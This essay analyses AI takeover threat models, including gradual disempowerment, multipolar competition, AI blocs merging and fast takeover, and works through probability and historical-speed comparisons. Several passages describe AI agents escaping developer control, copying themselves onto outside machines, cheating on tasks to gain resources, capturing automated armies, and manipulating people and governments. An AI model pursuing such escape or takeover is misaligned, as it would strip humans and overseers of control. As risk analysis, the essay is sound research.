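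*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario called the Production Web. Companies buy software that automates management, and those that refuse fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another and replace their workers with robots. Goods become cheap and plentiful, which makes it hard to prove harm in court. By the time people agree that the companies are not serving them, the factories are too well defended and too closely tied to basic human needs to shut down. The companies then use up resources that people need but machines don't, namely farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

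In one version of Critch's scenario, software replaces engineers before managers, and in another the banks automate instead of falling behind. The ending stays the same because competition rewards whichever company automates further. He calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that continues no matter who carries out each part. If he is right, aligning or shutting down one AI system would not be enough to prevent that ending, because another would take over its role.

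This path can be fast. In Critch's fastest version, automated trading organisations appear within a month, do business with almost every major company by day 150, and start covering the Earth with factories in the second year. Three of them lead the construction. When one begins to expand faster than the others, they agree to divide the planet into three sectors, and each fortifies its own in case of war. Humans die out even though the system stays tripolar.

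*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that any AI system seeks power. It argues that economies and states serve people largely because they need people. Pay for work makes up about 60% of American output and consumer spending about 70%, so firms mostly sell to people who earn their money by working. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. These pressures weaken if AI does the work, generates the tax revenue and runs the security forces. Governments that rely on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and answer to them less.

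Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can use their influence over one another to do harm as well as to correct problems. Tobacco companies, for example, used their wealth to sway both governments and public attitudes. A remedy may also just move the problem to another institution. If a state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the state even though it no longer needed them.

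Researchers disagree on an important question, whether people could stay safe as owners. A company could automate as fully as any other and still spend its profits on its shareholders, if its AI systems served them faithfully. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of emulated human minds that runs too fast for ordinary people to compete in. He expects ordinary people to lose their jobs, but thinks many could live on investments as retired people do, because the emulations would rely on the same property laws among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge's less hopeful comparison to England's landed aristocrats, who entered the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many stayed rich for generations, however, so the example is better evidence that owners lose influence than that they lose everything.

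Lasting plurality also requires that no AI system outgrow all the others. In a talk in December 2025, Millidge gave two reasons to expect that none will. First, most investments bring diminishing returns, and he thinks investments in intelligence do too. Second, when a species spreads widely in nature, others evolve to counter it, which is partly why the ocean contains many kinds of plankton rather than one. He compares this to a coalition against a leader, and notes that being stronger than any one rival is very different from being stronger than all of them combined. But plankton are a weak precedent for AI systems that could redesign themselves within months.

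Even if Millidge is right, having many rival AI systems would not by itself keep humans among the major powers. He expects competition to favour cooperation, and perhaps values like ours, but only among agents of roughly equal power. Humans would not meet that condition once AI systems did most of the work and fighting. Historical balances of power protected strong states, often at the expense of weak ones such as Poland, which its neighbours divided among themselves.

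Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes things worse. People also organise and resist, so he expects the path to branch, reverse or jump. This is a good objection to forecasts of smooth decline, but it does not show that the resisters would win. In one of Critch's versions, governments cannot shut the companies down without a civil war against them and the people who depend on them. Christiano described a similar problem in a lecture in November 2026. He said that an AI system could recruit human allies, set people with conflicting goals against each other, and leave the public unsure whether AI or the government was to blame (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

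### Gradual loss, then one winner

*What failure looks like* covers only the first half of this path, because it ends with several influence-seeking systems. To complete it, one system would still have to defeat the rest. Bostrom doubts that a balance of power would last, which suggests that one might.

The gradual handover could make that final contest easier to win. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a cyberattack on an automated army could give the attacker control of it, whereas most attacks only destroy an enemy's forces. Each unit a country automates is therefore another that an intruder might capture. The same would be true of automated factories and power grids, so cumulativity would rise as people handed over more to AI systems.

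Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, gives a reason to expect gradual loss of control to come before a sudden takeover. Today's AI agents can do many things but not reliably, and he thinks this protects people from a sudden takeover for now. Organisations will make AI reliable mostly by rebuilding human work around it. Waymo did something similar when it first ran its driverless cars in sunny suburbs with new, grid-patterned roads. On this view, people would already depend heavily on AI by the time it was reliable enough to seize power.

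### A takeover that comes first

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would kill everyone. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), an essay they co-wrote, explains why they expect little time to pass between human-level AI and superintelligence. Once computers can do a task, they usually become far better at it than people. In Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against a professional to never losing one. If AI research goes the same way, gradual loss of influence will hardly have begun before one system can defeat everybody. The comparison is imperfect, because a Go program can play itself millions of times under fixed rules, and there is no equivalent way to practise taking over a country.

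An early takeover requires a lead large enough to turn into control before rivals or governments respond. A state that raced ahead to dominate its rivals might not benefit from winning because, as Rendall and colleagues warn, a superintelligence that escaped control might dominate instead.

Christiano has moved towards expecting an early takeover. His 2019 essay allowed for one if AI progressed fast enough. The same problems would then arise inside one company instead of across the world. In February 2023 he gave a talk called *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, which he described as "a little bit on the crazier end".

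In November 2026, soon after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, Paul Christiano opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he called it "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. In an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. His main reason was that AI was doing more and more of the work in AI research.

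Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises the takeover Christiano has in mind. In this scenario, a swarm of AI agents gains control of the company that built it and copies itself onto outside computers. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the US government.

The first steps are less speculative than they were. A post by Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describes agents that escaped from OpenAI's control that year and hacked other companies. Swarms of them worked together to cheat on tasks and obtain resources, and chose leaders. They coordinated much better than the pairs of agents in the programming experiments. But none of these groups lasted, and breaking into a company is far easier than keeping control of a country.

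Christiano seems to have changed his mind more about speed than about causes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano's picture is close to one he might have drawn in 2016. Christiano's forecast also does not require a single winner. He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems, in the plural, pursue their own goals and "call the shots". This definition could include a very fast version of his 2019 scenario.

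He also worries that weak security could let thieves steal a leading company's models. Theft would help preserve several poles, but it would make the process harder to stop. A company that paused because its system looked dangerous could not count on the thieves to pause too.

### One bloc

Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent systems to act as one agent, and the rivals in *AI 2027* secretly cooperate against humans before they merge. Millidge suggests more tentatively that AI systems might find cooperation much easier than people do, and might combine their goals instead of trading. That would undermine his own case for plurality, because the members of a coalition that merged into a single agent would no longer be separate powers.

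When AI systems merge matters more to humans than how they merge. While governments can still shut the systems down, the systems have a common opponent and so a reason to unite. If they did, people could no longer rely on one system to report another's misconduct. Once humans have lost control, a merger changes only who rules them. Critch's three factory builders divide the planet but do not merge, since they keep separate aims and prepare for war.

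### Does a single winner refute slow failure?

If one AI system or bloc wins in the end, whether slow failure was only a brief stage in an ordinary takeover depends on the order of events. Suppose humans lose control in year 10 and one AI system defeats the others in year 30. The slow-failure account would then be right about why humans lost control and wrong only about the end state. Preserving the balance of power among the AI systems between years 10 and 30 would not have given control back to humans.

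If one system wins in year 2, while people still run the armies and most of the economy, then the slow-failure account was also wrong about the cause. People would have needed different precautions, aimed at the leading developers. Christiano now recommends something of this kind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano wants AI companies to stop working on better algorithms immediately.

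Many possible cases fall between these two. For example, a system might win in year 6 by capturing armies and power grids that people have already automated. If it would not have won had people automated less, the gradual handover was part of the cause, even though the end was sudden.

Even after losing control, humans might get better terms from several rival AI systems that wanted their help than from one ruler that did not need it. But Critch thinks competition makes runaway factory-building more likely, because it favours whoever produces fastest. A single ruler could stop such a race, though it might not want to do so for our sake.

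Because of the commitment problem, an AI system that expects a rival to overtake it and win permanently also has reason to strike early, perhaps before people depend on AI enough for the attempt to succeed. A failed attempt would give humans the kind of warning that Christiano feared in 2019 they might never get, while a successful one would turn a gradual loss of control into an early takeover.

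A simple model shows how much depends on the risk of being interrupted. If the yearly risk of a sudden takeover is constant, the chance that gradual loss finishes first is

*(1 − yearly risk)^(years that gradual loss takes)*

| Years that gradual loss takes | Chance it finishes first at a 5% yearly risk | Chance at a 20% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 51% |
| 5 | 77% | 33% |
| 10 | 60% | 11% |
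| 20 | 36% | 1% |

Christiano's estimate for full-speed development corresponds to a 20% yearly risk of AI takeover, or about 50% over three years. Critch wrote in 2024 that there was a 50% chance, on top of other dangers from AI, that humanity would gradually cede control and die out, and he placed most of that risk in the 2030s. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile, since at a 20% yearly risk, a gradual handover that took ten years would have only an 11% chance of finishing before a takeover. They could both be right if governments slow development enough to reduce the yearly risk, or if many of the takeovers Christiano fears are fast versions of what Critch describes.

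### Would centuries become months?

Hui's account of China covers the 435 years from 656 BC to Qin's victory in 221 BC. If a leading Chinese state took 100 years to double its power, which is a guess, the contest lasted a little over four doublings. The length of task that closed AI models could complete was doubling every 5.5 months, and at that rate the same number of doublings would take two years. Effective computing power was doubling about every two and a half months, and at that rate they would take 11 months.

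This conversion is too sensitive to its assumptions to use as a forecast. If power in ancient China took 200 years to double, both answers halve. The starting date matters even more. Counting from the start of Qin's reforms, 135 years before its victory, gives about seven months at the slower AI rate, while counting only its final campaigns, which took 15 years, gives less than one month. Hui's 320 years of European history, which produced no winner, convert to 18 months by the same method.

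Growth did not set the pace of these contests. Qin's success also depended on when alliances broke up and whether a bribed official could get an enemy general dismissed. Over its history, East Asia broke up as often as it consolidated, so Qin's unification of China in 221 BC was not an inevitable outcome that faster growth would simply have brought sooner.

Some important activities would speed up much less than others. Chip factories, for example, take years to build. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that protective measures in some fields depend on real-world work that AI cannot speed up much, and that the dangers depend on such work less. It adds that the spread of AI capabilities to more actors could help preserve checks on power.

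If everything did speed up equally, the order of events would stay the same. Rival AI systems would have as many chances to copy a leader or change sides as China's states had, but in less time. Humans would have fewer chances to act, because their elections and treaties would take as long as before. A two-year contest might leave time for one election. By the same reasoning, a balance among AI systems that survived ten years of such growth would have lasted through about 22 doublings, five times as many as the contest in China.
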